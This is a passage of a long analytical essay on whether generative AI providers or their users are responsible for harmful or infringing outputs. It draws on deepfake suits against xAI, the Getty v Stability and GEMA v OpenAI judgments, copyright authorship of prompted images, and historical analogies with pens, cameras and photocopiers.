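The private lawsuits have so far produced rulings on procedure. In California, women have filed a proposed class action over sexual deepfakes of them that Grok generated. A federal judge found their fear of retaliation reasonable and let them sue under pseudonyms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The court also declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable.

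In a further proposed class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the plaintiff alleges that xAI knowingly allows Grok to create child sexual abuse images and then trains Grok on them, so that it generates more. If proved, this would be an important difference from a pen, which stays the same whatever its last owner wrote. xAI would have used earlier abuse to shape the tool that later users get.

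xAI has made two different arguments in court. It made the pen argument in its complaint against a user over illegal images. That suit is a convenient place for the argument because a court could find the user liable without deciding whether xAI is liable too. The other argument concerns Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, who sued the company in New York. According to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*, xAI sued her in Texas, saying that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. That contract dispute has no bearing on who caused the pictures, but it shows another way Grok is unlike a pen. A provider sets continuing terms of use and can cut users off, which doesn't happen to someone who buys a pen.

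### Watermarks that nobody wanted

A trial in London has tested the claim that a model is a tool under the user's control. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial Getty had dropped its complaint about copyright in the outputs, partly because Stability had blocked the relevant prompts, but it kept a complaint about trade marks. Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a distorted version of the watermark that Getty or its sister site iStock prints across unlicensed photographs, and Getty said that this meant Stability was using its marks.

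Stability replied that the user, if anyone, was using the marks. European trade mark cases gave this argument some support. Google doesn't use a trade mark when it lets advertisers bid on the mark as a search keyword, eBay doesn't use the marks that appear in its sellers' offers, and Amazon didn't use a perfume brand's mark merely by storing bottles for another seller. In the Google case, the court said that "creating the technical conditions" for someone else's use isn't use. A company uses a mark only if it behaves actively and has direct or indirect control over the act of use.

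The case depended partly on who controlled the output. Stability's barrister, Hugo Cuddigan, first argued that the user was completely in control, but accepted that this was an overstatement when the judge questioned him. He had also suggested to an expert witness, Professor Farid, that "the model is a tool controlled by the user" and that a more detailed prompt gives more control. Farid called this partially true. He said users control what they ask for, but not what the company trained the model on or the guardrails it places on prompts and outputs. If nobody had trained the model on pictures of dogs, a user could ask for a dog repeatedly without getting one.

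Farid then compared Stable Diffusion with Photoshop. He said that when he paints a picture in Photoshop, he has "100% control because I am dropping every pixel into the image". A more detailed prompt gives him more control over Stable Diffusion, but "at some point I push a button and I lose control".

This describes the difference well, but it fits some uses of Photoshop better than others. Adobe has added generative functions to the program, and when a user selects part of a photograph and uses the software to fill it in, the user is no longer placing every pixel. The comparison should therefore be with a particular function, and a single picture may contain both parts the user painted and parts the software generated.

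In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, the judge, Smith (2025), accepted Farid's evidence. She agreed that one could describe Stable Diffusion in simple terms as a tool for generating images, but held that this "is not a complete description". Training largely determined how the model worked, and from version 2 onwards Stability had deliberately chosen the training data. Both sides' experts agreed that the watermarks appeared because some training images had watermarks. She held that this was Stability's responsibility, and that the company had done more than create technical conditions for someone else.

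Smith also heard from a Stability employee, Ms Hodesdon, that the company's hosted service used software to check outputs for harmful content and return an error message instead of a picture if it found any. Other software scanned prompts for celebrities' names and modified the prompts where necessary. Smith found that Stability had less control over people who downloaded the model, since they could change the code and train the model further on their own data. But she still rejected the claim that these users were wholly responsible, because the weights and, for later versions, the code came from Stability.

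Smith's most useful point for other disputes draws on Stability's own argument that no customer would try to generate a watermark, because it spoils the picture. She thought this undermined the company's case. If users don't want watermarks, don't ask for them and can't predict them, it is hard to see how users control when they appear. In her view, only Stability had meaningful control over them.

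Getty's own counsel had said earlier in the litigation that users, not Stability, commit the offence when they prompt the model for child sexual abuse material. Stability cited this and asked why the same rule shouldn't apply to innocent prompts that happen to produce watermarks. Smith replied that the statement was true but "not the full story", because users seek out the abusive pictures but can get watermarks without seeking them.

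Stability had a cleverer argument about prompts containing the words "news photo", which were especially likely to produce a watermark. Stability had stated in its documentation that the model wasn't meant for making factual or true representations of people or events, so it argued that anyone who asked for a news photo was using the model outside its intended purpose and should be responsible for the result. Smith answered that use outside a product's intended scope isn't misuse. A user who types those words may greatly raise the chance of a watermark without choosing or wanting one, or knowing that the words have this effect.

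The distinction between sought and unsought outputs explains why the pen comparison seems right for some complaints and absurd for others. Everything a pen writes is sought, apart from blots. But Smith was only asking how an average consumer would regard an unwanted watermark, since trade mark law depends on what consumers perceive. She did not have to decide whether a provider shares responsibility for a sexual image that a user sought, and she had excluded references to child abuse images from Getty's case at trial.

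The finding of infringement was also narrow, covering certain watermarks from early versions of the model. Smith found no evidence that any user in the United Kingdom had generated a watermark with two later versions, and she called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". Getty lost its main remaining copyright claim, that the model itself was an infringing copy of its photographs.

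In December 2025, Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, gave Getty permission to appeal on that copyright claim but refused Stability permission to challenge the trade mark findings, saying its grounds had no real prospect of success. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty was to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal does not cover what Smith said about tools and control.

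### Song lyrics and simple prompts

A week after the London judgment, a court in Munich considered outputs that the user had clearly asked for. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The lyrics had been in the training data. With web search turned off, GEMA's lawyers asked OpenAI's chatbot questions such as what the lyrics of a named song were, or how its chorus went. The chatbot still returned altered versions of the lyrics.

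OpenAI argued that the person who typed the prompt was responsible for the copy of the lyrics. LG München I rejected this argument in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). To decide who made a copy, German courts borrow a test from criminal law, which distinguishes a perpetrator from a helper by who had control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*). The court found that OpenAI had this control because it selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them, and was responsible for how the models were built and what they memorized. The prompts were simple and prescribed none of the text, and the court held that typing one did not make the user the person who made the copy.

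The court said that, as an exception, control might pass to a user who provokes an output, but it didn't explain what provoking would involve. It might include pasting in most of a song and asking for the missing line, or spending an afternoon getting around a refusal. OpenAI could also call some of GEMA's tests provocation, because GEMA's lawyers had set up customized versions of the chatbot with instructions describing it as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. The court still called the prompts simple. It seems right that such an instruction shouldn't shift responsibility, because it tells the model to be accurate and contributes no words of the song.

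OpenAI also compared itself to an internet radio recorder, a service that makes private copies of broadcasts and for which German law treats the user as the one who makes the copy. Its other comparison was to an online marketplace that isn't responsible for its sellers' offers. The court replied that the models weren't recording devices and that OpenAI had largely shaped what they contained. By that reasoning, OpenAI was more like the company that engraves the stamp than the one that makes the pen.

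The London and Munich judgments are only partly consistent. Smith found Stability responsible for watermarks because users didn't want them. In Munich the users wanted the lyrics and named the songs, yet the court still held OpenAI responsible. So an output that a user asks for isn't always the user's act in law. This may be because a user who types a song's title only identifies the lyrics, while the company alone supplies them.

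It also matters whether the request is innocent. People who ask a chatbot for song lyrics, as many do all the time, have little reason to wonder whether its operator has a license, but someone who asks for a sexual picture of a colleague knows everything that makes the picture wrong. The user doesn't have to draw anything, but moral responsibility doesn't depend on drawing ability. The Munich test of who controls the act was made to allocate legal responsibility for copies, and a user who lacks control under that test may still be very much to blame.

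The ruling isn't final, because OpenAI has appealed. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, noted that the appeal was still open in July 2026, when the same court decided a similar case. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an online case summary, lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The EU's highest court may also address who acts when a chatbot answers. In November 2026 one of its advisers gave his opinion on a Hungarian publisher's complaint about Google's chatbot Gemini. That opinion, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026), considers, among other questions, whether it is the provider that uses the publisher's articles. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports his view that Gemini's use of publishers' articles to answer questions may breach copyright rules. The court has yet to decide the case.

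### Counting what the user contributed

Since the pen rule depends on the user supplying all of the content, it is tempting to measure how much of an output the user supplied. Information theory offers a unit for this, the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a writer picks each word from about 2,000 equally likely words, each word carries about 11 bits, because 2 multiplied by itself 11 times is 2,048. A 15-word prompt then carries

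15 × 11 = 165 bits.

A compressed picture might take up 500 kilobytes, which is

500 × 8,000 = 4,000,000 bits.

On this count, the user supplied about one part in 24,000 of the picture, or 0.004%. The estimate is crude because real words aren't equally likely and a different picture might be ten times larger or smaller, but no reasonable correction would bring the two numbers close together. A writer using a pen chooses every word on the page, so there is no such gap.

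A defender of xAI could calculate the user's share differently. The random part of a generated picture usually starts from a single number, called the seed. According to the Munich judgment, the same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers. Anyone with the model and the same software settings can therefore recreate the picture exactly from the prompt and the seed. If the seed is 32 bits long, the two total 165 + 32 = 197 bits, of which the user supplied 165, or 84%.

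Both calculations are correct. The 0.004% figure compares the prompt with the picture alone, so everything the user didn't write counts as the model's contribution. The 84% figure measures only what is needed beyond the model, so it leaves out everything the company put in during training. Choosing between them requires deciding whether to count the company's contribution, which is what the two sides were already arguing about.

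A more basic problem with using either number to assign blame is that most of the bits in a picture have nothing to do with why it is wrong. Suppose someone asks for a nude picture of a named colleague. Picking out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits, and specifying nudity takes a few more. Fewer than 40 bits therefore specify what makes the picture wrong, and all of them are in the prompt. The model adds several million more bits for details the colleague doesn't object to, such as the wallpaper and the light from the window. Similarly, someone who hires a killer may give little more than a name and an address, and we don't consider him less guilty because the killer worked out the details.

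When a user instead uploads a photograph of the colleague and asks for an alteration, the photograph may contain millions of bits, so by this count the user appears to have supplied most of the result. But the user's blame has hardly changed, because in both cases the user decided that the picture should show this person undressed, without their permission.

A long prompt can also fail to determine the feature that makes the output wrongful. In July 2026 the Munich court ruled on Suno, a company whose service generates songs (LG München I, 2026). GEMA's staff and lawyers had pasted in the full original lyrics of six songs (for one, only the chorus was in dispute), with each title and a musical style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They did not specify melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. At 11 bits a word, 250 words of lyrics would carry 2,750 bits, almost 17 times as many as the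 15-word prompt. But GEMA objected to the music, and it argued that lyrics determine only which syllables of a tune carry the stress. The court largely found for GEMA and prohibited Suno from reproducing altered versions of the songs in its outputs. This judgment isn't final either.

In the Suno case, GEMA's side entered the same prompt 176 times for the song "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno produces two recordings per prompt, so they would have had 352 to choose from. GEMA said that its other attempts had also produced infringing music and that it had picked the most striking examples for the court. Choosing one recording out of 352 adds only about 8.5 bits of information, but such a choice can matter morally. For example, a user might never mention a colleague in the prompt but keep generating faces until one looks just like her, then save that picture to humiliate her. The user chose to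 keep the likeness even though chance produced it. Selection can turn a feature the user did not seek into one they do seek, at least from the moment they see it and decide to go on. Posting the picture is a further act, subject to separate rules on publishing.

Asking where the feature that makes an output wrong came from is a better method than counting bits. One could run the same prompt on several models, or many times on one. The nude picture of the colleague would appear with any model able and permitted to produce it, because the prompt specifies it. A Getty watermark would appear only with models whose makers trained them on Getty's watermarked pictures. An invented fraud conviction might appear once in fifty attempts, and not at all with a model that gives no answer when uncertain. The test doesn't give a precise share of blame, but it directs attention to the right part of the output.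 Copyright offices ask a related question when they decide whether a person who writes prompts deserves credit for the picture, but they look at its artistic expression, which may have nothing to do with the harm.

If the test shows that the feature came from the prompt, the pen comparison is a good argument that the user is to blame. It is a much weaker argument for excusing the provider of a hosted model. A pen manufacturer escapes blame both because it adds nothing to the content and because it isn't there when its customer writes, whereas the provider's computers handle every request.

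### When the law restricts paint

Governments sometimes regulate a tool even when its user decides all the content. American cities, for example, have limited who can buy spray paint in order to reduce graffiti. In 1992 Chicago banned the sale of spray paint and large markers within the city. Manufacturers and retailers sued, and in *National Paint & Coatings Association v. City of Chicago* (1995) a federal appeals court upheld the ban. The court found it enough that a legislature could rationally think the ban would reduce graffiti, so the city didn't have to prove at a trial that it would.

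New York City had less success with a law that banned people under 21 from possessing spray paint or broad-tipped markers and banned shops from selling these to them. A group of young artists challenged the law as a violation of free speech. In *Vincenty v. Bloomberg* (2007), another federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the city from enforcing it against people aged 18 to 20 while the case continued. The law probably burdened much more speech than necessary, because it kept paint from young adults who wanted to paint on canvas as well as from those who wanted to paint on other people's walls.

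Neither court suggested that paint companies had committed vandalism. A legislature can restrict a product because misuse is common and hard to police, without claiming that its seller did anything wrong. The pen argument therefore doesn't protect Grok from regulation, even if one accepts every step of it. xAI would need to argue, as the New York artists did, that a restriction burdens lawful users too much.

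That argument is often harder to make for a hosted model than it was for paint. Manufacturers can't make spray paint that works on canvas but not on a stranger's garage door, so a city has to either allow the paint or take it away from some people. A model provider can refuse to generate one kind of picture without restricting the rest of the service, although its filters will make mistakes and a badly drafted law could push it to refuse medical illustrations or satire as well.

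## Cameras: who gets the credit and who gets the blame

A camera does far more of the work of making a picture than a can of spray paint does. The photographer aims it and presses a button, and the lens and film form a picture that the photographer may not know how to draw. The camera is therefore a better comparison for an image generator than a pen, because a machine produces the picture but a person is still in charge.

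Copyright law usually treats the photographer as the author of a photograph, so the photographer gets the credit. The photographer also gets the blame. If a landlord secretly photographs his lodger in the shower, he is responsible for the picture, and the company that made his camera isn't. The rules for credit and blame exist for different reasons, so a person who deserves no credit for a generated picture could still deserve blame for it.

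### How photographers became authors

In the 1880s the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait he called "Oscar Wilde No. 18", and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company sold copies of it without his permission. Sarony sued and won $600 for the plates and the 85,000 copies the firm had sold or offered for sale. On appeal the firm argued that the Constitution lets Congress protect only the writings of authors, and that a photograph has no author because a machine simply reproduces whatever is in front of it.

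In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Napoleon Sarony, who had photographed Oscar Wilde. The Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and relied on the trial court's findings that, before the exposure, Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The picture owed these features to him, even though the camera recorded them.

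The Court left open whether ordinary photographs have authors, allowing that the firm's argument might be right about them. Later courts have protected photographs quite freely, but only for what the photographer contributed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a case about an AI-generated picture, cites a 2013 decision about a photograph of a father outside a church with his daughter riding piggyback. That court held that the copyright didn't cover the pose, their clothes, or the church against a bright blue sky, since the photographer had created none of these.

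Nobody in *Burrow-Giles* complained that the portrait had harmed Wilde, so the Court didn't need to ask who would be to blame if it had. The landlord is to blame for his photograph because he chose his lodger as the subject and knew that she hadn't agreed. It doesn't matter whether he arranged the light. He would be just as guilty if he had hidden an automatic camera in the bathroom and left the house, even though he might have made no artistic choices.

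Cameras also limit this kind of abuse in a way that image generators don't, because they can record only what is in front of them. The landlord needs access to the bathroom, while someone with an image generator may need only a picture from a colleague's profile page. Even so, for about two decades, phone makers have given most phones sold in Japan and South Korea a shutter noise that owners can't easily turn off, to deter secret photographs.

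### Whether prompting is like taking a photograph

The U.S. Copyright Office has had to decide whether writing a prompt is like what Sarony did. Its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to give users authorship of the output (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

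One of the Office's examples was a picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the image included things the prompt specified, but the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, coloring, size, pose or facial expression. The picture also contained a human hand that didn't belong there. Sarony, by contrast, decided how Wilde would sit and what he would wear.

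Some commenters pointed out that photographers depend on luck too. A wildlife photographer can set up a camera and wait, without knowing when an animal will step into the frame, and still own the copyright in the picture. The U.S. Copyright Office replied that what matters is "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". The wildlife photographer is still mainly responsible for how the picture looks. The Office said that a user who keeps revising a prompt is "re-rolling the dice" until something acceptable appears.

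This line is hard to draw consistently. The Office treats some AI functions as mere assistance that doesn't affect copyright, such as removing an unwanted object from a photograph or showing how a person might look when older. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI Generated Works* objects that the Office never explains why users have more control over these functions than over other AI tools that follow their directions. The objection seems right, at least for object removal, because the software invents whatever fills the gap and the user can only accept the result or try again.

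American courts have so far decided only the easiest case. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture that he said his "Creativity Machine" had made autonomously. He listed the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that an author must be human, partly because copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, which makes no sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Since Thaler claimed no creative role for himself, the appeals court didn't decide how much a person has to contribute to count as the author.

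Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney produced four pictures each time, and he eventually chose one, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Office was willing to register his own changes if he gave up any claim to the part Midjourney had generated, but he refused and sued.

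Allen argues that the U.S. Copyright Office applies a double standard, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). Photographers get copyright even when the camera produces something unexpected, but the Office expects AI users to control the details precisely. In its brief, the Office agrees that using a machine doesn't prevent someone from being an author, but it finds nothing in Allen's account that amounts to posing the subject or arranging the costume. Allen had said only that his prompts covered matters such as the scene, tone, colors and composition, and had refused to disclose their wording because doing so might be like explaining a magic trick.

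The Office's best evidence is that repeating a prompt produces different pictures. Twelve pictures from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" all show a green ceramic owl, but the shape, the shade of green and the eyes vary. The Office argues that the person who wrote the prompt therefore can't have decided how any of them would look. This is a good argument about short prompts, but it is weaker for systems that let a user correct a picture one detail at a time. The Office notes that Allen's case doesn't concern the models released since early 2025 that allow some of this.

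Both sides finished their written arguments early in 2026. The case was still before the court in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and no ruling has been reported since. Ankit Sahni has also sued, over a picture for which he supplied much more than words. He photographed a sunset over a building and had software redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. IP & Media Law Updates points out that it isn't clear what the Office would want Sahni to disclaim, because both the photograph and the choice of style were his.

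In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court accepted the camera comparison. Li had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion and posted it online, and Liu had used it to illustrate a poem, without the watermark that identified Li. The court held that Li was the author because Li had selected and ordered the prompts, set the technical parameters and kept adjusting them until the picture was satisfactory. It observed that cameras have become more capable and leave photographers less to do, but that the law still protects photographs that reflect a photographer's original intellectual contribution. It ordered Liu to apologize and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

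The Copyright Office asks who determined the details of the picture, while the Beijing court asked whether Li had put enough thought and taste into it. The court also rejected the model's designers as authors, since they had made a tool and had not intended to make this picture. A company that wants users to take responsibility could cite this reasoning, but the ruling concerned only who owned a harmless picture. Three months later, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable because its image service had produced pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman for users who asked for them. So even if a court treats users as authors, the provider can be liable for what they generate.

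### Too little control for credit, enough for blame

Under the American approach, prompts give users too little control over a picture to make them its authors. This seems at first to conflict with what xAI says about Grok, which implies that users have enough control to be the only wrongdoers.

A user can be to blame for a picture without being its author. Suppose a man pays a painter for a nude portrait of his neighbor, without her knowledge, and hangs it in the local pub. Authorship requires control over the expression, meaning the particular way the picture shows its subject. The man chose neither the pose nor the colors, so he isn't the author. But he is to blame, because he decided that the picture would show her naked and knew that she hadn't agreed. Blame requires only that he controlled the feature that made the picture wrong and knew that it was wrong.

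Credit and blame can therefore come apart in either direction, as the following examples show.

| What the user does | Is the user the author, on the Copyright Office's approach? | Is the user to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a nude picture of a named colleague | No | Yes, because the request specifies both the person and the nudity |
| Asks for a colleague's biography, in which the model invents a fraud conviction | No | Not for the invention, though perhaps for passing it on |
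| Paints a landscape and has a model extend the sky, where a distorted watermark appears | Yes, of the painted part | No |
| Writes a libelous essay and has a model correct the spelling | Yes | Yes |

Effort also counts differently for credit and blame. How hard someone worked is irrelevant under American copyright law, so Allen's 624 attempts don't help his claim. If someone made 624 attempts to get a convincing nude picture of a colleague, the number would be strong evidence of determination and would rule out an accident.

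Choosing among outputs can also be enough for blame even if it may not be enough for credit. Allen relies on a 1951 decision about engravings, in which a federal appeals court remarked that if a clap of thunder makes a copyist's hand slip, the copyist may adopt the resulting variation and copyright it. The Copyright Office replies that this applies to a person's own slips and doesn't let anyone adopt a picture that something else made. Allen concedes that picking up a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner. But a user who keeps generating faces until one looks like a colleague can be blamed for choosing that face.

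It is harder to show that the user is the *only* wrongdoer, and here the copyright argument works against the company. The Office says that prompts "function more like instructions to a commissioned artist". But the painter of the nude portrait is also to blame, because she knew what the man wanted and could have refused. If prompting is like commissioning a picture, we have to ask who takes the painter's place, since nobody proposes to punish the model. The company is an imperfect fit because nobody who works there read the request or picked the colors, but it built and runs the system that does the painter's work, and it can make the system refuse.

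A company that calls its model a neutral tool under the user's control will therefore have trouble also arguing that the model decides how the picture looks and so the user isn't its author. Most companies have little reason to deny that users are authors. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, assign to the user whatever rights the company has in an output. But a company might want to claim that nobody owns its customers' pictures, so that it can reuse them without paying, while telling a court that those customers alone are responsible for the harmful ones.

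Such a company would have to show that what makes the picture wrongful came from the prompt, even though most of the picture didn't. It could show this for the nude picture of the colleague, but not for the watermarks in the Getty case, which users neither asked for nor wanted. It would also have to explain why it was not at fault for fulfilling the request. Copyright law doesn't help with this, because the reasons for denying users authorship have nothing to do with whether the company could have recognized and blocked the request.

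Users can be inconsistent too. Someone who claims a whole picture expresses his conception can't easily say the model alone is responsible if the picture turns out to copy another artist's work. He may not have known about the copying, which could excuse him morally. But if he wants credit for details he didn't plan, he should expect people to hold him responsible for some of them as well.

### Experiments on credit, blame and wording

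*Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp et al., 2023) describes a similar imbalance in how we judge people who use AI to write. It argues that users of language models can't take full credit for the good text the models produce, but that it still seems right to hold them responsible for harmful uses and for carelessness in checking accuracy. Credit usually depends on skill or effort, and a model greatly reduces the need for both, but blame requires neither. A student who submits a brilliant generated essay has achieved little, but is still to blame if it cites books that don't exist, however little effort it took.

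The asymmetry is between the credit and the blame that one person deserves, so we can't infer from it whether a company shares the blame. Much of the blame is also for what people do with an output, such as submitting it unchecked, rather than for generating it. Similarly, setting a camera to automatic makes a good photograph less impressive but doesn't excuse the landlord.

In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) report a preregistered experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. The participants judged people who had produced something beneficial or harmful with an ordinary language model, with a model personalized by training it on the user's earlier writing, or with no AI at all. They generally gave users more credit for beneficial results if the model was personalized. The type of model made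 no significant difference to how much they blamed users for harmful results, with a partial exception among the Chinese participants.

This is roughly what we would expect if credit depends on how much of the user's own work is in the result, while blame depends on something else. British participants also blamed people more for a harmful result if those people had used a language model of either kind than if they had used none, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI reduces a person's guilt. Participants may have thought that relying on a model was itself careless. The experiment measured only judgments about users, so it can't show whether people who blame the user more also blame the company less.

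How people assign responsibility also depends on how someone describes the machine. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for more than $430,000. The French collective Obvious had produced it with the help of code that a programmer, Robbie Barrat, had shared online, and people disagreed about who deserved the credit. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports in its first study that people differ in how humanlike they consider an AI that makes art, and that those who consider it more humanlike assign it more responsibility.

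In a second study, Epstein and colleagues told some participants about an artist who used AI as a tool, and told others about much the same events but described the AI as an agent that created the work. Participants who read the agent version assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had developed the system. Wording can therefore change how people divide responsibility between the user and the maker, even when both have done the same things. So an AI company has an interest in calling its system a tool, and its critics have an interest in describing it as an agent, for example by saying that Grok "undressed" someone.

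The experiment is now several years old, and few of its participants would have used the kind of system they were judging. Most people now have some experience with chatbots, which might make them less easily swayed by a single description or more inclined to see the machine as a person. A more recent survey gives some support to the second possibility. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year and found that they became 34% more humanlike in that time. The study measured how the metaphors relate to trust in AI and willingness to use it, but not how they affect blame.

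These studies can't establish who is responsible, because they measure public opinion and the public can be wrong. Epstein's result gives us reason to distrust our first reaction to any such comparison, because a change of wording can alter our verdict without justifying the change.

### Polaroid in South Africa

Camera makers usually escape blame because they don't know who will misuse a camera or how. Polaroid lost this excuse in 1970. South Africa's apartheid government required Black adults to carry passbooks containing their photographs, which the police used to control where they could live and work. Polaroid sold an instant camera system called the ID-2 that was well suited to making these photographs because it could produce them in about a minute.

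In October 1970 two Black Polaroid employees in Massachusetts, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, discovered that the company's products were being used for the passbooks. They organized a protest movement and called for a boycott until Polaroid left South Africa. In January 1971 Polaroid announced what it called an experiment. It would stop selling to the South African government but keep supplying other customers through its local distributor, Frank & Hirsch, which would raise its Black workers' pay. The historian Eric Morgan describes the dispute in *The World Is Watching* (2006).

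The photographs were ordinary portraits, neither indecent nor false. They were wrongful because people had to sit for them as part of the passbook system. The government was the main wrongdoer, but once Polaroid knew about the passbooks, it was in much the same position as the shopkeeper whose customer has said he plans to stab someone. Polaroid wasn't excused by the fact that it didn't share the government's aims, or that the government could buy cameras elsewhere. It could also have stopped supplying the passbook offices without hurting innocent customers, such as families taking holiday snapshots.

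Unlike most toolmakers, Polaroid could also disable products it had already sold. Its instant cameras were useless without instant film, so if the company withheld the film, even cameras sold years earlier would stop working once their owners ran out. The provider of a hosted model can cut off users more quickly, while the maker of an open-weight model is more like a company that has given away the camera with an endless supply of film.

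Polaroid relied on its distributor, Frank & Hirsch, to carry out the ban on government sales. In November 1977 *The Boston Globe* reported that Frank & Hirsch had secretly kept selling film to the government, and Polaroid then ended its business in South Africa. Once Polaroid knew what its film was used for, it owed the people in the photographs both a ban and checks that its distributor was following it. AI companies that sell access to their models through other firms face a similar problem, because they may never deal with the person who writes the prompt. When the model runs on their own computers, though, they can at least see which firm sent the request, while Polaroid had no such record of where its film went.

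## Printers and photocopiers: who makes the copy

Someone using a photocopier chooses only which page to copy and makes none of the choices that Sarony made in his studio. If a student copies a whole textbook on a library's machine, American courts use the volitional-conduct rule to decide whether the student or the library made the copy. Under this rule, the direct infringer is whoever causes the machine to make that particular copy. AI companies now use the rule to argue that users, rather than the companies, make the copies of films and newspaper articles that appear in outputs.

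"Volitional" is a slightly misleading word, because direct infringement carries strict liability. A printing firm that runs off a pirated novel infringes the copyright even if it believes the publisher has a license. According to an article in the National Law Review, courts dealing with automated systems have asked whether there was "some element of volition or causation", not whether anyone copied consciously. *A Deep Look at Copyright’s Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Goranin, 2025) describes the rule as one of proximate causation, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible.

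### Three cases about automatic copying

The rule comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic, posted writings by the church's founder to an online discussion group. His messages passed through Netcom, an internet access company, whose computers automatically stored them for 11 days and relayed them to other computers. An earlier court had held that even a temporary copy in a computer's working memory legally counts as a copy. By that reasoning, Netcom seemed strictly liable, but so did the owner of every other computer that had relayed the messages.

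The judge avoided this result by comparing Netcom to the owner of a copying machine who lets the public use it. He ruled that Netcom had not directly infringed, but he let the copyright owners pursue a separate claim that it had contributed to Erlich's infringement after they complained. Clarida (2025), in *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, says that the requirement has since become indispensable for deciding liability in website cases.

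*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) concerned the cable company Cablevision's plan to let customers record programs on hard drives at the company's premises, using a remote control at home. A federal appeals court held that the customer would make the copy. It saw a significant difference between asking an employee to copy something and giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically.

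Cablevision did more than a copy shop does, because it chose which channels customers could record. The court thought this was too little to make it the copier, since Cablevision didn't choose the programs on those channels. But the court left open whether someone could contribute so much to a copy that they would be directly liable even though another person had made it. That question matters for generative AI because the company contributes far more than a choice of channels.

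In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a service that sent broadcast television to subscribers over the internet. Aereo gave each viewer a separate tiny antenna and a separate copy of the program, so that it could argue that each viewer was operating private equipment. The Court held, six to three, that Aereo itself was performing the programs publicly. The majority relied mainly on Aereo's similarity to the cable companies that Congress had brought under copyright law in 1976.

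Dissenting in Aereo, Justice Antonin Scalia accused the majority of inventing a "looks-like-cable-TV" standard without explaining when it applied. That is a fair objection to any argument from likeness, whether or not he was right about the case. The majority ruled on public performance, not the making of copies, and lower courts have continued to apply the volitional-conduct rule.

### From the copy shop to the video library

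Scalia's own comparison was with a copy shop that rents out photocopiers. One customer lawfully copies his child's drawings, and another unlawfully copies a famous artist's photographs. The shop isn't directly liable for either because it doesn't choose what to copy. A video-on-demand service such as Netflix also responds automatically to its customers, but it chooses the films, and Scalia thought this was enough to make it directly liable. He grouped Aereo with the copy shop, comparing it to one that gives its customers a library card.

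Some copy shops do the copying for their customers. In 1991 a federal court held the chain Kinko's liable for copying book excerpts into course packets, although professors had chosen the excerpts. So a customer's choice of material doesn't protect a business from liability when its employees make the copies.

The table arranges these services by who supplies the protected work and who selects it, and adds three uses of a hosted model.

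| Service | Who supplies the work | Who selects it | Who makes the copy in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service photocopier | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Shop whose staff copy what customers bring | Customer | Customer | Shop |
| Cablevision's remote recorder | Cablevision, through its channels | Customer | Customer |
| Video on demand | Service | Service chooses the catalog, customer chooses the film | Service, in Scalia's view |
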